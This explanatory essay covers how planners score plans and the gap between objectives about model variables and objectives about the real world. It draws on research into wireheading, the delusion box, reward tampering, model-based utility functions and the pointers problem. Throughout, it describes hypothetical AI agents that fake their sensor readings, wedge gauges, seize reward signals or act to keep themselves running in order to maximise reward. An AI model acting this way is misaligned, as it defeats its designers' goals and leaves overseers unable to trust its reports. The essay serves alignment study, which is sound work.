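# Planning objectives defined inside a world model and objectives about the actual world

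## How a planner scores plans, and three things it could be scoring

A planner searches over candidate plans, predicts the result of each one with a model, and picks the plan whose predicted result scores best. Navigation software does this when it compares routes by estimated travel time, and many robots and game-playing programs work in much the same way. The model is called the planner's world model, and it is an internal representation of how states follow from earlier states and actions. It can leave out most of reality. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, requires only that it capture the properties relevant to its purpose, as a model of the atmosphere does for weather forecasting.

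The score comes from a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Navigation software, for example, ranks two routes by comparing its predictions of how each trip would go. Both the predictions and the scores exist inside the software, which raises the question of whether such a planner prefers some states of the real world to others or its ranking concerns only its own model. The answer depends largely on what the utility function takes as its input.

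### The planning loop

*LaLa-World* (2026), a paper on a world model for robots that describes actions in ordinary language, explains planning with a person who wants to move a cup from hand to table without hitting anything. The person imagines a few movements, pictures where each would leave the cup, and chooses the one that brings it closest to the right spot. A robot goes through the same steps:

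1. **Propose.** A search procedure generates candidate sequences of actions.
2. **Predict.** An encoder turns the current camera image into a list of numbers, the latent state. The world model computes the next latent state from this one and the first action, then the one after that, until it reaches the end of the candidate sequence.
3. **Score.** The planner encodes a picture of the goal in the same way and measures the squared distance between the predicted final state and the goal. A small distance is a good score.
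4. **Compare.** The planner ranks the candidates. The search then draws new candidates that resemble the best ones, and the planner predicts and scores again.
5. **Return.** After a set number of rounds the planner outputs a plan.

The camera image is an observation, meaning data that the planner receives. The numbers in the latent state are latent variables: the model infers them from observations and never observes them directly. If M stands for the world model and U for the utility function, the planner looks for the plan p with the highest value of

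E_M[ U(outcome) | p ],

the average utility of the outcomes that M predicts for p, weighted by the probabilities that M gives them. Nothing from outside M enters the expression once the search has begun. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026), which studies planners of this type, makes the same point about the cross-entropy method, the usual search procedure: the distance inside the model decides the ranking of candidates, and nothing else does.

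Saying that a planner "picks the best" plan simplifies slightly. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) examined two planners released by other researchers. These planners average the top-scoring candidates from the last round and execute that average, which they never scored. A robot also seldom follows a plan to its end. It carries out the first part, takes a new observation and plans again, which corrects some of its mistakes. On PointMaze, a simulated task in which a ball has to reach a marked region, one of the planners succeeded in 77.1% of 144 trials with a single plan and in 91.0% with replanning.

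That correction is missing when a planner hands its plan over to people or other systems to carry out, unless somebody reports back on how the work is going. The question about preferences also matters most in practice for these handed-over plans. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed that advanced AI could take the form of many services with bounded tasks, instead of a single agent that pursues goals in the world. One of them is a design and planning service, whose core formulates, simulates and scores candidate designs for people to choose among. Drexler holds that no component of such a service has the task of optimizing "a utility function over states of the world", so the classic dangers of goal-pursuing agents need not arise. *Decomposing agency capabilities without desires* likewise finds it coherent that a system could supply useful plans for a user's goals while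 having no goals of its own. But a service that scores simulated designs does maximize a utility function over something. If that something amounts to the state of the world, the service looks more like an agent that acts through its clients. If it is only the state of a simulation, Drexler's description holds, and the concern is whether plans that do well in the simulation also do well outside it. Drexler revisited the proposal in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* and judged that its abstract model fitted current AI quite well, although language models had developed in ways the report had not foreseen.

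### What the utility function takes as input

A planner computes an observation-based objective from the sequence of observations it will receive, o₁, …, o_T, such as camera images, gauge readings or reward signals. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) illustrates the characteristic danger with a hypothetical self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug makes the car appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving.

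A model-based objective takes as input the variables z of the planner's world model, including latent ones. Bill Hibbard proposed such objectives in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) for agents that have to learn their models from experience.

A world-directed objective scores the actual state of the world, s, regardless of how the planner's model represents it. Most of what people want from a machine has this form. In an example from Arbital's *Environmental goals*, the designers want an apricot on a plate, while the machine receives a video feed and a signal from a person who presses a button when they see an apricot there. The machine could get the same signal by using a convincing fake apricot or by seizing the button.

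Textbook notation makes it easy to slide from one of these objectives to another. Zhu begins with the partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical framework for acting on incomplete information. The agent receives observations that depend on the environment's state s, and the reward r(s, a) depends on that state and the agent's action a, so the objective is world-directed. A few pages later, Zhu's planner minimizes dist(z, z_g), the distance between a predicted latent state and a goal latent state. Zhu warns against confusing z with s, because the agent constructs z from its history of observations and actions, and the two need not correspond one to one. The switch is justified by a principle called certainty equivalence, under which the planner treats the learned model as an approximation to the true environment and optimizes accordingly. This is sound engineering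 advice, but it replaces a world-directed objective with a model-based one.

*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* (2021), an essay on the theory of agents, sorts agents by exactly this feature, the input of the utility function. It draws a boundary between agent and environment and distinguishes four inputs:

- states of the environment, as for a machine that maximizes the number of paperclips in the universe;
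- observations, as for a video-game player that values the sight of a high score;
- the agent's own internal states, as for a "happiness bot" that values only being happy;
- actions, as for a "twitch bot" that values only twitching.

Mixtures are possible too. A utilitarian who refuses on principle to do certain things has a utility function over environment and actions together.

This scheme has no separate category for model-based objectives. They differ from objectives about internal states, even though the model is internal to the agent. The happiness bot scores its own future state, while a planner with a model-based objective scores what its model predicts about something else, such as a cup. The essay classifies the paperclip maximizer under environment states, but its formal treatment of the example notes that many of the functions involved are infeasible to compute, so in practice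 the agent would approximate them with abstractions. An environment-based agent that uses such abstractions is a planner with a model-based objective. Calling it environment-based describes what its designers hope the abstractions represent.

### A flood-planning service

Suppose a river town uses a planning service to prepare for high water. The service has one sensor, a gauge that reads either "dry" or "wet", and must choose between two plans. Plan A opens a relief gate upstream. The town then stays dry with probability 0.9, and the gauge reads "dry" with probability 0.85. The gauge is imperfect, and in at least 5% of cases it reads "wet" while the town is dry. Plan B wedges the gauge so that it always reads "dry", and leaves the river alone. The town then stays dry with probability 0.5. Every objective below gives 1 for dry and 0 for wet, so a plan's expected score is a probability.

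| Objective | Plan A: open the gate | Plan B: wedge the gauge | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation-based: the gauge reads "dry" | 0.85 | 1.0 | B |
| Model-based: the variable "town dry", in an accurate model | 0.9 | 0.5 | A |
| Model-based: the variable "town dry", in a model that equates dryness with the reading | 0.85 | 1.0 | B |
| World-directed: the town is in fact dry | 0.9 | 0.5 | A |

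The two model-based objectives have the same specification, word for word, but recommend opposite plans. They differ in their binding, the link between the specification "town dry" and the model variable the planner uses to compute it. That variable tracks the water in the streets in the accurate model, but tracks the gauge in the other model, despite the label "town dry". Testing the service on its own sensor data would not expose the faulty binding, because a model that equates dryness with the gauge reading could predict every reading correctly, including the effect of the wedge. Whether a model variable has a referent at all, a thing in the world to which it corresponds, is a further problem.

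In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe a thought experiment with nearly the same structure. An AI operates the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond. It searches over sequences of actions, predicts what the camera would show after each, and selects a sequence whose predicted video is rated as good by a second model trained on human judgments. Some sequences swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and their videos look fine. Christiano and colleagues observe that the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere among its internal variables to predict correctly what a tampered camera will show. The model can therefore contain the information that would mark such a plan as bad, even though the objective doesn't use it because it is a function of the video alone.

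The observation-based objective in the table depends on a single reading. An objective could instead use the whole record of actions and observations and give no credit for a "dry" that follows a wedging, in which case it would choose plan A. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* shows that this always works in principle if some deterministic policy reliably does the task, because the reward function can be written to give reward only as long as the agent has followed that policy. But the paper also notes that anyone able to write this reward function could more easily program the policy directly. A list of forbidden tricks is more practical, but it covers only the tricks its author thought of.

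Requiring human approval helps with plan B, since no town council would accept it. It helps less in the SmartVault, where Christiano and colleagues suppose that many action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. Drexler proposes a separate safeguard for advice. Let q be the probability that the client accepts a plan, v its value if carried out, and v₀ the value of what happens otherwise. A service that optimizes for results maximizes qv + (1 − q)v₀, which it can raise by persuading the client to accept. Drexler would have it maximize only v, so that it gains nothing from persuasion. This removes one motive for slanted advice but doesn't solve the flood example, because plan B, once accepted, still produces a reading of "dry" every time. Drexler acknowledges that avoiding options that meet an objective in a perverse way depends on the quality of the options and of their assessment.

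If plan B is unavailable and the only alternative to opening the gate is to do nothing, every objective in the table selects the gate, because doing nothing makes both a dry town and a "dry" reading less likely. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* argues that behavior usually cannot settle which type of utility function an agent has. For example, an agent that does not know it can fool its sensors acts the same whether it values observations or the environment. Arbital describes a toy problem based on this idea. During training, the machine's actions stay within a narrow range, in which the reward signal coincides with the apricot on the plate. Later the range widens to include easier ways of producing the signal. Good behavior in the narrow range is equally likely from a machine that optimizes the signal and one that optimizes the apricot.

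### Why no planner computes the world-directed objective

The service can calculate every line of the table except the last, where the example stipulates the figures 0.9 and 0.5. A real planner scores its candidate plans before their outcomes happen, and the outcomes of the plans it rejects never happen. Waiting until after the flood would not fully solve the problem, because the service would still learn about the town only through its gauge. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* states more generally that a belief state, the planner's summary of what it has seen so far, cannot hold more information than the history of actions and observations it summarizes. If that history does not show whether the streets are dry, no function of the planner's beliefs can show it.

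Zhang and Li measured how much a planner's scores can differ from actual results. They took sets of 64 candidate plans, including those from the last round of the planner's own search, executed every plan from the same starting point, and compared the scores with the outcomes. With a small search on PointMaze, the final set contained a successful plan in 130 of 144 episodes, but the top-scored plan succeeded in only 81. They then rescored each plan using the observation it actually produced instead of the predicted one. On a scale where 0 means always choosing the best candidate and 1 means choosing at random, the error on PointMaze fell from 0.61 to 0.06, so wrong predictions had caused nearly all of it. On Push-T, a task of pushing a block to a target, the error fell only from 0.58 to 0.53. Even perfect predictions would have helped little there, because distance to the goal image was itself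 a poor measure of success.

They could do this because their world was a simulator, which, unlike a river, they could reset and run 64 times. When a plan is about the physical world, the planner always computes its score from a stand-in, an observation or model variable that may or may not track what its users care about. Calling its objective world-directed is therefore a claim about how the stand-in relates to the world, which the planner's code alone cannot establish.

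## Model-based utility functions

Plan B in the flood example is to wedge a gauge, which earns a perfect score on an observation-based objective whatever happens to the town. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, generalized this trick as the delusion box and argued that several quite different kinds of planning agent would use it. Bill Hibbard proposed model-based utility functions in response. A planning agent with such a function scores what its model infers about the world, so a fake observation doesn't raise its score unless the model treats the observation as real.

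### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau based their agents on AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, but it is useful in theory because it finds the best strategy for its objective. If it behaves badly, the cause is therefore the objective rather than a weak search.

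The delusion box sits between the agent and the rest of the world. Each action has two parts, a move in the world and a short program for the box. The box applies the program to each observation from the world, and the agent receives the result. At first the program passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can replace it with any other. Taping a picture over a camera lens would have the same effect, and Ring and Orseau think it likely that an intelligent agent in the real world will find some shortcut of this kind.

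Take an agent whose observations include a reward between 0 and 1 and whose objective is the total reward over a fixed number of future steps. Let P be the probability it assigns to the existence of the box, and r the average reward per step that it expects to earn honestly if the box exists, with r below 1. The agent can program the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. That is worth at least P per step, since it brings full reward if the box exists and at worst nothing if it doesn't. Leaving the box alone is worth at most

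rP + (1 − P),

which allows the agent r if the box exists and, generously, full reward if it does not. The box is the better choice once P > rP + 1 − P. Moving the terms with P to one side gives P(2 − r) > 1, or

P > 1/(2 − r).

The threshold is about 0.67 for r = 0.5, 0.83 for r = 0.8, and 0.99 for r = 0.99. Both bounds are biased against using the box, so the agent starts using it at this threshold or sooner. A larger reward for honest work raises the threshold but never to 1, and the agent can become sure enough that the box exists by exploring. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, includes a grid world with one special tile. An agent that steps on the tile replaces all its later rewards with the largest number the program can use, about 10¹⁶, which is far more than it could earn through honest play.

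When an agent interferes with the measurement of its reward in this way, researchers call the behavior wireheading. The name goes back to experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954, in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate the reward centers of their own brains and neglected to eat. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) classifies wireheading as a subset of reward hacking, which is the exploitation of loopholes in a reward function.

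Giving the agent a goal instead of a reward does not help if observations define the goal. Suppose the agent scores 1 once its observations show the goal reached, and every step of delay halves the value. If the box can fake the necessary observations in two steps and the real task takes five, using the box is worth at least P/4 and doing the task at most 1/32, so the agent prefers the box whenever P exceeds 1/8. An agent that seeks correct predictions will also use the box, because it can program the box to produce a sequence that is easy to predict. Ring and Orseau found one exception, a knowledge-seeking agent, which seeks observations it considers improbable and so has little use for a box that only runs programs the agent has written. They present these results as "statements" with "arguments", not as theorems, and conclude that the knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general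 AI.

A reward-seeking agent in the box can still see what goes on around it, because it has to falsify only the reward and can let all other information through. Ring and Orseau also considered environments that can alter the agent's program. Under simplifying assumptions, the reward-seeking agent's best strategy is then the same as that of an agent that aims only to survive, because it can go on collecting its fake reward as long as its program stays intact. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have a harder choice, because to benefit from the box they must replace the observations that would warn them of danger.

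### Hibbard's construction

*Model-based Utility Functions* rejects the knowledge-seeking agent as too specialized, because designers want machines that pursue goals of the designers' choosing. Hibbard took the alternative from introspection. His dogs are out of sight, but he is confident that they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges that they are reasonably happy. He bases that judgment on a mental model, which he has inferred from what he saw and heard earlier. Since he cares about the dogs, he has reason to avoid any delusion that would stop him from knowing how they are. (Watching a film is harmless, he adds, because it updates only his model of make-believe worlds.)

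The construction gives an artificial agent the same arrangement in three steps.

**Infer a model.** Let h be the agent's history so far, the record of its actions and observations (a₁, o₁, …, a_t, o_t). The agent considers a set of programs, each of which predicts observations from actions and may contain random elements. Hibbard's examples use dynamic Bayesian networks, which consist of variables and rules for how each variable depends on the others. The agent selects the program

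λ(h) = argmax_q P(h | q) · 2^(−|q|),

where P(h | q) is the probability that program q produces the observations in h, given the actions, and |q| is the length of the program. The second factor favors short programs. For example, take a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, whatever the agent does. If the agent has observed 1, 0, 1, then P(h | q) is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A program that always outputs 1 is shorter, but it gets probability zero and drops out. During a training period the agent follows a separate utility function that makes it explore and learn. Afterwards it switches to the one its designers care about.

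The designers have to write the utility function before they know which variables the learned model will contain. So they write a specification, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", and add whatever helps to identify Smith and his health, including a name and address, photographs and recordings. A matching procedure then searches the model for a structure that fits the specification and binds the two. Hibbard assumes such procedures exist and does not design them.

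**Take the expected utility.** Let z be a history of the model's internal states, and u_q(h, z) the utility that the bound specification gives to it. The agent does not observe z, and many different z may fit the same h, so it averages over them:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z).

Hibbard (2014) derives the weights from Bayes' theorem in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. P(z | h, q) is proportional to the probability that the model passes through the states z, given the agent's actions, times the probability that those states and actions produce the observations in h. Both factors depend on the actions, so if the agent has switched on a delusion box, the box explains the resulting observations under the model, and they provide no evidence about z. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent cannot make this correction because its utility function takes only observations as input.

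A plan's score is the average of u over the histories that might follow from it. The score therefore depends on what the agent will be able to infer later, which is why honest observation has value. AIXI's model of its environment is not finitely computable, but Hibbard proves that u(h) is finitely computable if the model is a dynamic Bayesian network, exact or approximate, and the matching procedure always halts.

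Other researchers also looked for ways to replace AIXI's reward. Alex Mennen, in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012), objected that AIXI can optimize only the input it receives, not aspects of the world that it cannot observe. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) treats such proposals rigorously and proves that an optimal policy exists for every continuous utility function over histories. Continuity here roughly means that events in the very distant future cannot change the utility by much. Without it, there may be no best policy. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, an agent earns 1 − 1/t by acting for the first time at step t, so it should act at some point, but waiting one more step is always better. Their framework covers Hibbard's proposal because u(h) is still formally a function of the agent's record of actions and observations,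 even though the model determines which function it is.

### A hidden bit in a seven-step cycle

Hibbard's first example is a world of three bits in a row. At each step every bit moves one place to the right and the last one drops out. The new first bit is 1 if the old middle and last bits differed, and 0 if they were equal. Starting from 1, 0, 0, the world goes through seven configurations and returns to the beginning:

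| Step | First bit (visible) | Middle bit (hidden) | Last bit (visible) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With probability 0.01 at each step, the new first bit takes the opposite of its usual value, and the world jumps to another point in the cycle or to three zeros. If it reaches three zeros, it stays there until the next error.

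The agent has two readings, one for the first bit and one for the last. It also has a switch that serves as the delusion box. While the switch is on, the agent sets both readings itself. Its actions never affect the three bits. At every step it makes a guess, and its utility is 1 if the guess equals "the environment variable that is not observed" and 0 otherwise.

Before it can use this specification, the agent has to discover that there is a hidden variable. Two visible bits have only four combinations, so they cannot generate a seven-step pattern alone. If the agent turns the switch on for a few steps and then off again, the pattern has usually continued in the meantime. Some hidden state must therefore track the position in the pattern, and the shortest model that explains this has three bits of internal state. Hibbard checked for equally short alternatives with a program that tried 1,458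 candidate cases, and only the true rule reproduced the pattern. He still describes the agent as very likely, but not certain, to learn the right model. For instance, the random errors might happen to match the agent's guesses, and the agent would then learn a dependence that does not exist.

In the learned model, exactly one variable, a hidden bit, fits the specification. If p is the probability that this bit is 1, the best guess has an expected utility of p or 1 − p, whichever is larger, which ranges from 0.5 for complete ignorance to 1 for certainty. An agent rewarded for a pair of ones in its readings would turn the switch on at once and leave it on. The agent with the model-based utility function gains nothing from the switch, since invented readings neither change the hidden bit nor help the agent guess it.

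Turning the switch on also makes the agent less accurate about the hidden bit. That bit always equals the first bit of the previous step, so an agent that keeps watching can copy its last reading and always be right. After one blind step, it has to calculate the bit from earlier readings and will be wrong 1% of the time. The errors accumulate as long as the switch stays on. By the rules of the example, the agent's accuracy falls to about 96% after 7 blind steps, 72% after 70 and almost 50% after 700. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* gives 0.99 for an observing agent and 0.5 for one in the box. The first figure is slightly too low, but the ranking is right, and the agent's model predicts it. Hibbard's Proposition 3 states the result, which is that this agent will not turn the switch on.

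### A visible bit that the agent has to predict

In the second example, the utility function concerns a variable that the agent does observe, to check whether the agent resists the box only because the box has no access to the hidden variable. The world has a single visible bit, which keeps its value for four steps and is then reset to 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent has one reading of this bit, which it can again override. Its utility is 1 if its guess from the previous step equals "the environment variable that is observed".

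Suppose the agent sees the bit's current value before it guesses the next one. It will be right in the three of every four steps when the bit does not change, and in half of the remaining steps. Its expected utility is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it keeps the box on, it learns nothing about the bit and can only guess, so its expected utility is 0.5.

The result depends on what the specification binds to. The agent's model contains both the bit and the reading, and "the environment variable that is observed" could easily describe either. Hibbard's agent learns to tell them apart because an overridden reading returns to its earlier value when the override ends, so something else must have stored that value. The specification then binds to the stored bit. Had it bound to the reading, the agent could have guessed 1, set the reading to 1, and scored perfectly forever:

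| Variable the objective uses | Expected utility with honest readings | Expected utility with the box always on |
|---|---|---|
| The bit in the environment | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| The reading | 0.875 | 1.0 |

Both rows describe model-based objectives, but only one of the objectives protects against delusion. The other has the same fault as the flood model that equated dryness with the gauge reading.

The figures compare an agent that never uses the box with one that always does. An agent whose model also tracks the four-step cycle could use the box some of the time. It needs to observe the environment without the box once after each change, and it could use the box for the other three steps without losing anything. Its utility function gives it a reason to observe without the box only when it would learn something.

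### Why the agent keeps observing, and when it has no reason to

Hibbard explains both examples the same way. To maximize u(h), the agent has to sharpen the probabilities P(z | h, q), which requires it to keep observing. This explanation fits agents that get utility by guessing, but it needs to be amended for the goals that designers are more likely to choose, such as John Smith's health.

Suppose that Smith is healthy with probability 0.7 and the agent can do nothing about it. If the agent does not look, u(h) is 0.7. If it looks, u(h) becomes 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3, so the average is still 0.7. The more precise estimate is therefore valuable only when the agent can act on it, for example if a blood test shows which of two medicines Smith needs. Similarly, a flood-planning service that works from day to day has a reason not to tamper with its gauge, because it uses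 the readings to decide when to open the gate. When the agent has no such use for information, Hibbard's protection ensures only that it gains nothing by faking observations.

The incentive to observe also disappears in a deterministic world that the agent has already learned. If the error rate in the first example is zero, an agent that knows the rule and the current configuration can calculate the hidden bit for all time, so it loses nothing by turning on the switch. Hibbard acknowledges this exception. The agent gains nothing by entering the box either, but because the two options are equally good, any small advantage, such as the power saved by turning off a sensor, would determine its choice.

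Hibbard replies in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that the actual universe is stochastic, so no agent will ever predict it perfectly. That is a good answer for an agent whose model reflects the randomness. But the agent decides by its model, which can be deterministic even if the world is not. In Hibbard's formulas, the agent selects the single most probable program and plans as if that program were true. If the program is deterministic and contains an error, the agent will see no value in the observation that would expose the error. An agent that planned with several candidate models, as AIXI does, would have a reason to run the test that distinguishes between them.

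### What the construction takes for granted

*Model-based Utility Functions* states that it demonstrates its claim with examples and does not prove it for any broad class of agents. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* later gave more general conditions for a version called belief-based rewards. The function that computes the reward must interpret the agent's internal state correctly, because otherwise the agent may enter states that the function misinterprets. Observations must also reveal, at least sometimes, how the task is going.

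The paper's example meets both conditions. A simulated robot collects diamonds in a grid world, and it can in effect tape small pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. Adding a fifth picture makes all of them fall off. Because the robot starts with a clear lens and can always clear it again, keeping track of the real diamonds helps a model predict the robot's observations. A reward based on that part of the model encourages the robot to collect real diamonds.

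The construction also needs prior knowledge about the world. Hibbard distinguishes three situations. In a game such as chess, the designers know the environment completely and can write the utility function directly in terms of a finished model. In the physical world, they know enough to describe people, buildings or pollution levels and can expect a good model to contain them. If they know nothing about the environment, they have nothing to specify, and a model-based utility function is impossible. Hibbard points out that the alternatives have much the same problem. Defining a goal by observations requires some idea of what the observations will mean, and relying on the environment to deliver an accurate reward requires knowing a good deal about it.

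*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) supports the last point with a theorem that no agent can be sure of doing well if nothing limits how the reward signal can be wrong. For example, a robot might observe a high reward whenever it stands in the shower. It may suspect that the shower has corrupted the signal and bake cakes instead, but for all it knows, the reward for cakes is the corrupt one. It can't tell which without some assumption about how errors arise.

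Even when the designers know a lot, a specification may match nothing in the learned model, or more than one thing. For example, "the environment variable that is not observed" has no match in a world with no hidden variable and two matches in a world with two. The agent then either fails or keeps learning in case a match appears. As it learns, a specification that already matched one thing in the model may come to match another.

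Model-based utility functions also require an accurate model. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, accepts this but doesn't consider it a special weakness, because an agent with a bad model will have simpler and more serious accidents than wireheading. For example, a man who mistakes the pistol on his table for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair. This reply works for mistakes that show up in ordinary life, but less well for the flood model's mistake, which no gauge reading would expose.

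The agent might still rewrite its own utility function so that entering the delusion box no longer scores badly. Hibbard's Proposition 4 rules this out under certain assumptions. The agent evaluates every proposed change by its present utility function, and a successor with different goals would do no better by that standard. The proof requires that the agent discount the future at a constant rate, that it modify itself only for a strict improvement, and that the environment can neither read nor write its program. Ring and Orseau's survival argument drops the last assumption. The proposition holds for any utility function, not just model-based ones, so it would also preserve the utility function of an agent that seeks reward.

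### Reward as evidence about utility

Hibbard's method requires designers to express what they want in terms that will match a model they have not seen. If the model is a neural network, they may be unable to interpret it even once it exists. Rewarding an agent for good results is far easier. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, tried to combine the ease of reward with the safety of a utility function over states. Their agent treats reward as evidence about an unknown utility function, which it tries to maximize.

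In this setup, the agent's action leads to a state s of the world. A person or program with the true utility function issues a reward equal to the state's utility. The agent receives only what its sensor reports, which can differ from that reward if the agent has tampered with the sensor. The agent uses a distribution B to predict what will happen, including the probability B(r | s) that the sensor will report reward r in state s. It also assigns a probability C(u) to each candidate u being the true utility function. When a reward r arrives, the agent discards every candidate that gives the state a utility other than r and rescales the probabilities of the rest, which yields C(u | s, r).

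This is not yet enough to prevent wireheading, as a chess example shows. The agent can leave the game in a neutral position or lose it. It considers two candidates for the true utility function:

| Candidate | Probability C(u) | Utility of the neutral position | Utility of losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ (the true one) | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| u₂ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the agent loses on purpose and fixes its sensor to report a reward of 1. Only u₂ is compatible with a reward of 1 for losing, so the agent becomes certain of u₂, which values the outcome at 1. The neutral position is worth 0 either way, so the agent prefers to lose and tamper. Everitt and Hutter prove more generally that every candidate that survives the update gives the state a utility equal to the reported reward. The expected utility of a plan therefore equals its expected reward, and the agent acts exactly like an ordinary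 reward-seeker.

To remove the incentive, they restrict the agent to actions that keep its two sets of probabilities consistent. For every state that an action might lead to, the rewards that B predicts must have the same probabilities as the rewards that C implies. Losing with a fixed sensor fails this test. B gives a reported reward of 1 a probability of 1, whereas C gives it only 1/3, the probability of u₂. Under any permitted action, the agent expects its beliefs about utility to stay the same on average, so it cannot plan to shift them in a convenient direction. It can still learn. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in the fridge for milk: the decision to look should not change one's opinion about the milk, but the sight of it should. The value of a plan reduces to

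V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s),

summed over states and candidates, and the reported reward no longer appears in it. Losing now scores 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, and the agent prefers the neutral position.

The designers need some states in which they are sure that the sensor is intact, so that they can match C to B, but they do not have to list the forbidden kinds of tampering or find the sensor in the agent's model. In a toy experiment with ten candidate utility functions and seven possible rewards, two well-chosen intact-sensor states were enough. The experiment had 20 states, which combined five situations with four sensor conditions: intact, inverted, stuck at −3 and stuck at 3. An ordinary reward-seeking agent always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. Under most settings, an agent bound by the consistency rule could choose only states with an intact sensor.

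The theorem removes the motive for tampering but does not guarantee that no tampering will occur. In the neutral chess position, for example, both candidates predict a reward of 0, so a sensor stuck at 0 passes the test there. The theorem also covers only an agent that acts once and receives one reward, and Everitt and Hutter left longer sequences as an open question. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while they act on it. It calls a learning process "unriggable" if the agent cannot push the process toward a reward function the agent prefers, and "uninfluenceable" if the outcome depends only on the environment. With a riggable process, an agent may follow a policy that is certain to lower its reward according to every reward function it is considering.

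Everitt and Hutter also reexamined Hibbard's argument and find it convincing for a utility function that ignores the condition of the agent's sensors. They prove that such a function gives no incentive for delusion. But the sensors are part of the world, and a good model will include them. A utility function equal to whatever reward the sensor reports is therefore also a function of the modeled state, and an agent that maximizes it will tamper. Hibbard told them that his model-based functions differ in spirit from the functions in their proof, though they think a similar argument covers both. The sensor-based function is especially problematic for an agent that has to learn its utility function, because it agrees with every reward the agent could ever receive, genuine or faked. No reward can count as evidence against it, so the designers can keep the agent from settling on it only by excluding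 it or giving it a low probability at the start.

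## The pointers problem: what the variables in a model refer to

Hibbard's agent needs a procedure that matches a specification such as "John Smith is healthy" to a variable in a learned model, and Hibbard assumed that one exists. John Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, asked what the procedure would have to find when the specification comes from a person. The things people care about are variables in their own mental models. To the person, these variables feel like pointers to real things, roughly as a pointer in a computer program holds the location of something else. The problem is to say what, if anything, these pointers point to, and how an AI could use the answer as its objective.

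### Valuing what one cannot see

Most variables in a person's model of the world are latent: the person infers trees, cars and other people from light and sound. This evidence seldom makes the inferences certain. Even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video, and what looks like a smile can be a grimace. Yet people mostly value the things they infer, not the light and sound themselves.

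People also care about the true values of these variables, not just their own estimates. Someone whose friend went missing ten years ago may hope that the friend is living happily, and believing it would not fulfill the hope. One reader of the essay suggested that people want a friend's happiness to be real because false appearances tend to break down later, so what they care about is their own future estimates. Wentworth later gave an example that counts against this. Suppose a customer pays to have a name engraved on a plaque on a spacecraft that will leave the solar system. If a technician removes the plaque just before launch, the customer will never find out, so their estimates will never change, but they still haven't got what they paid for.

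An AI that learns a person's estimates of value instead of the true values can badly misjudge what the person wants. In Wentworth's example, an AI tries to learn what a person wants by showing pictures from possible futures and asking the person to rank them. One future contains a massacre in a remote country, but none of its pictures show it, so the person ranks that future as high as the same future without the massacre. In a few other futures, the pictures include news photographs of mass graves, and the person ranks those futures low. The AI concludes that the person wants massacres kept out of the news.

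The AI could instead describe its possible actions and ask the person to rank those. That works only if the person's model of the world is accurate and can represent each action, and the person can use it to work out the consequences. People who lived before modern science could not have ranked plans that involve genetic engineering.

Wentworth states the problem for an idealized person who has a causal model, a network of variables X with arrows from causes to effects. Some of the variables are the person's own actions, X_a. The person chooses the action x_a with the highest value of

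E[ u(X) | do(X_a = x_a) ],

where "do" means that the person sets the action from outside the network, so only its effects count. The utility function u takes the variables themselves as input, including latent ones. The expectation E is the person's estimate of u. An AI that helps the person should therefore raise u(X), but all that the person can compute, and all that rankings or choices can reveal, is the estimate.

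The person does not have to compute most of the variables. If u is a sum u₁(X₁) + u₂(X₂) + … and a decision affects only X₃, the person only needs to compare values of u₃(X₃). This lets someone value the happiness of strangers they will never meet or think about. The person's reasoning may therefore contain no estimate of the other variables for the AI to copy.

In this setting, the pointers problem is to determine which functions of which variables, in the environment or in another agent's model, correspond to the latent variables in the person's model, and what makes such a correspondence correct.

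### Variables without a referent

Some latent variables correspond to nothing in the actual world. A person who wants ghosts to be happy wants them to be truly happy, as with the missing friend. If there are no ghosts, no state of the world fulfills the wish, and it is unclear what an AI should do. The same problem arises when people want a perpetual motion machine, which physics rules out.

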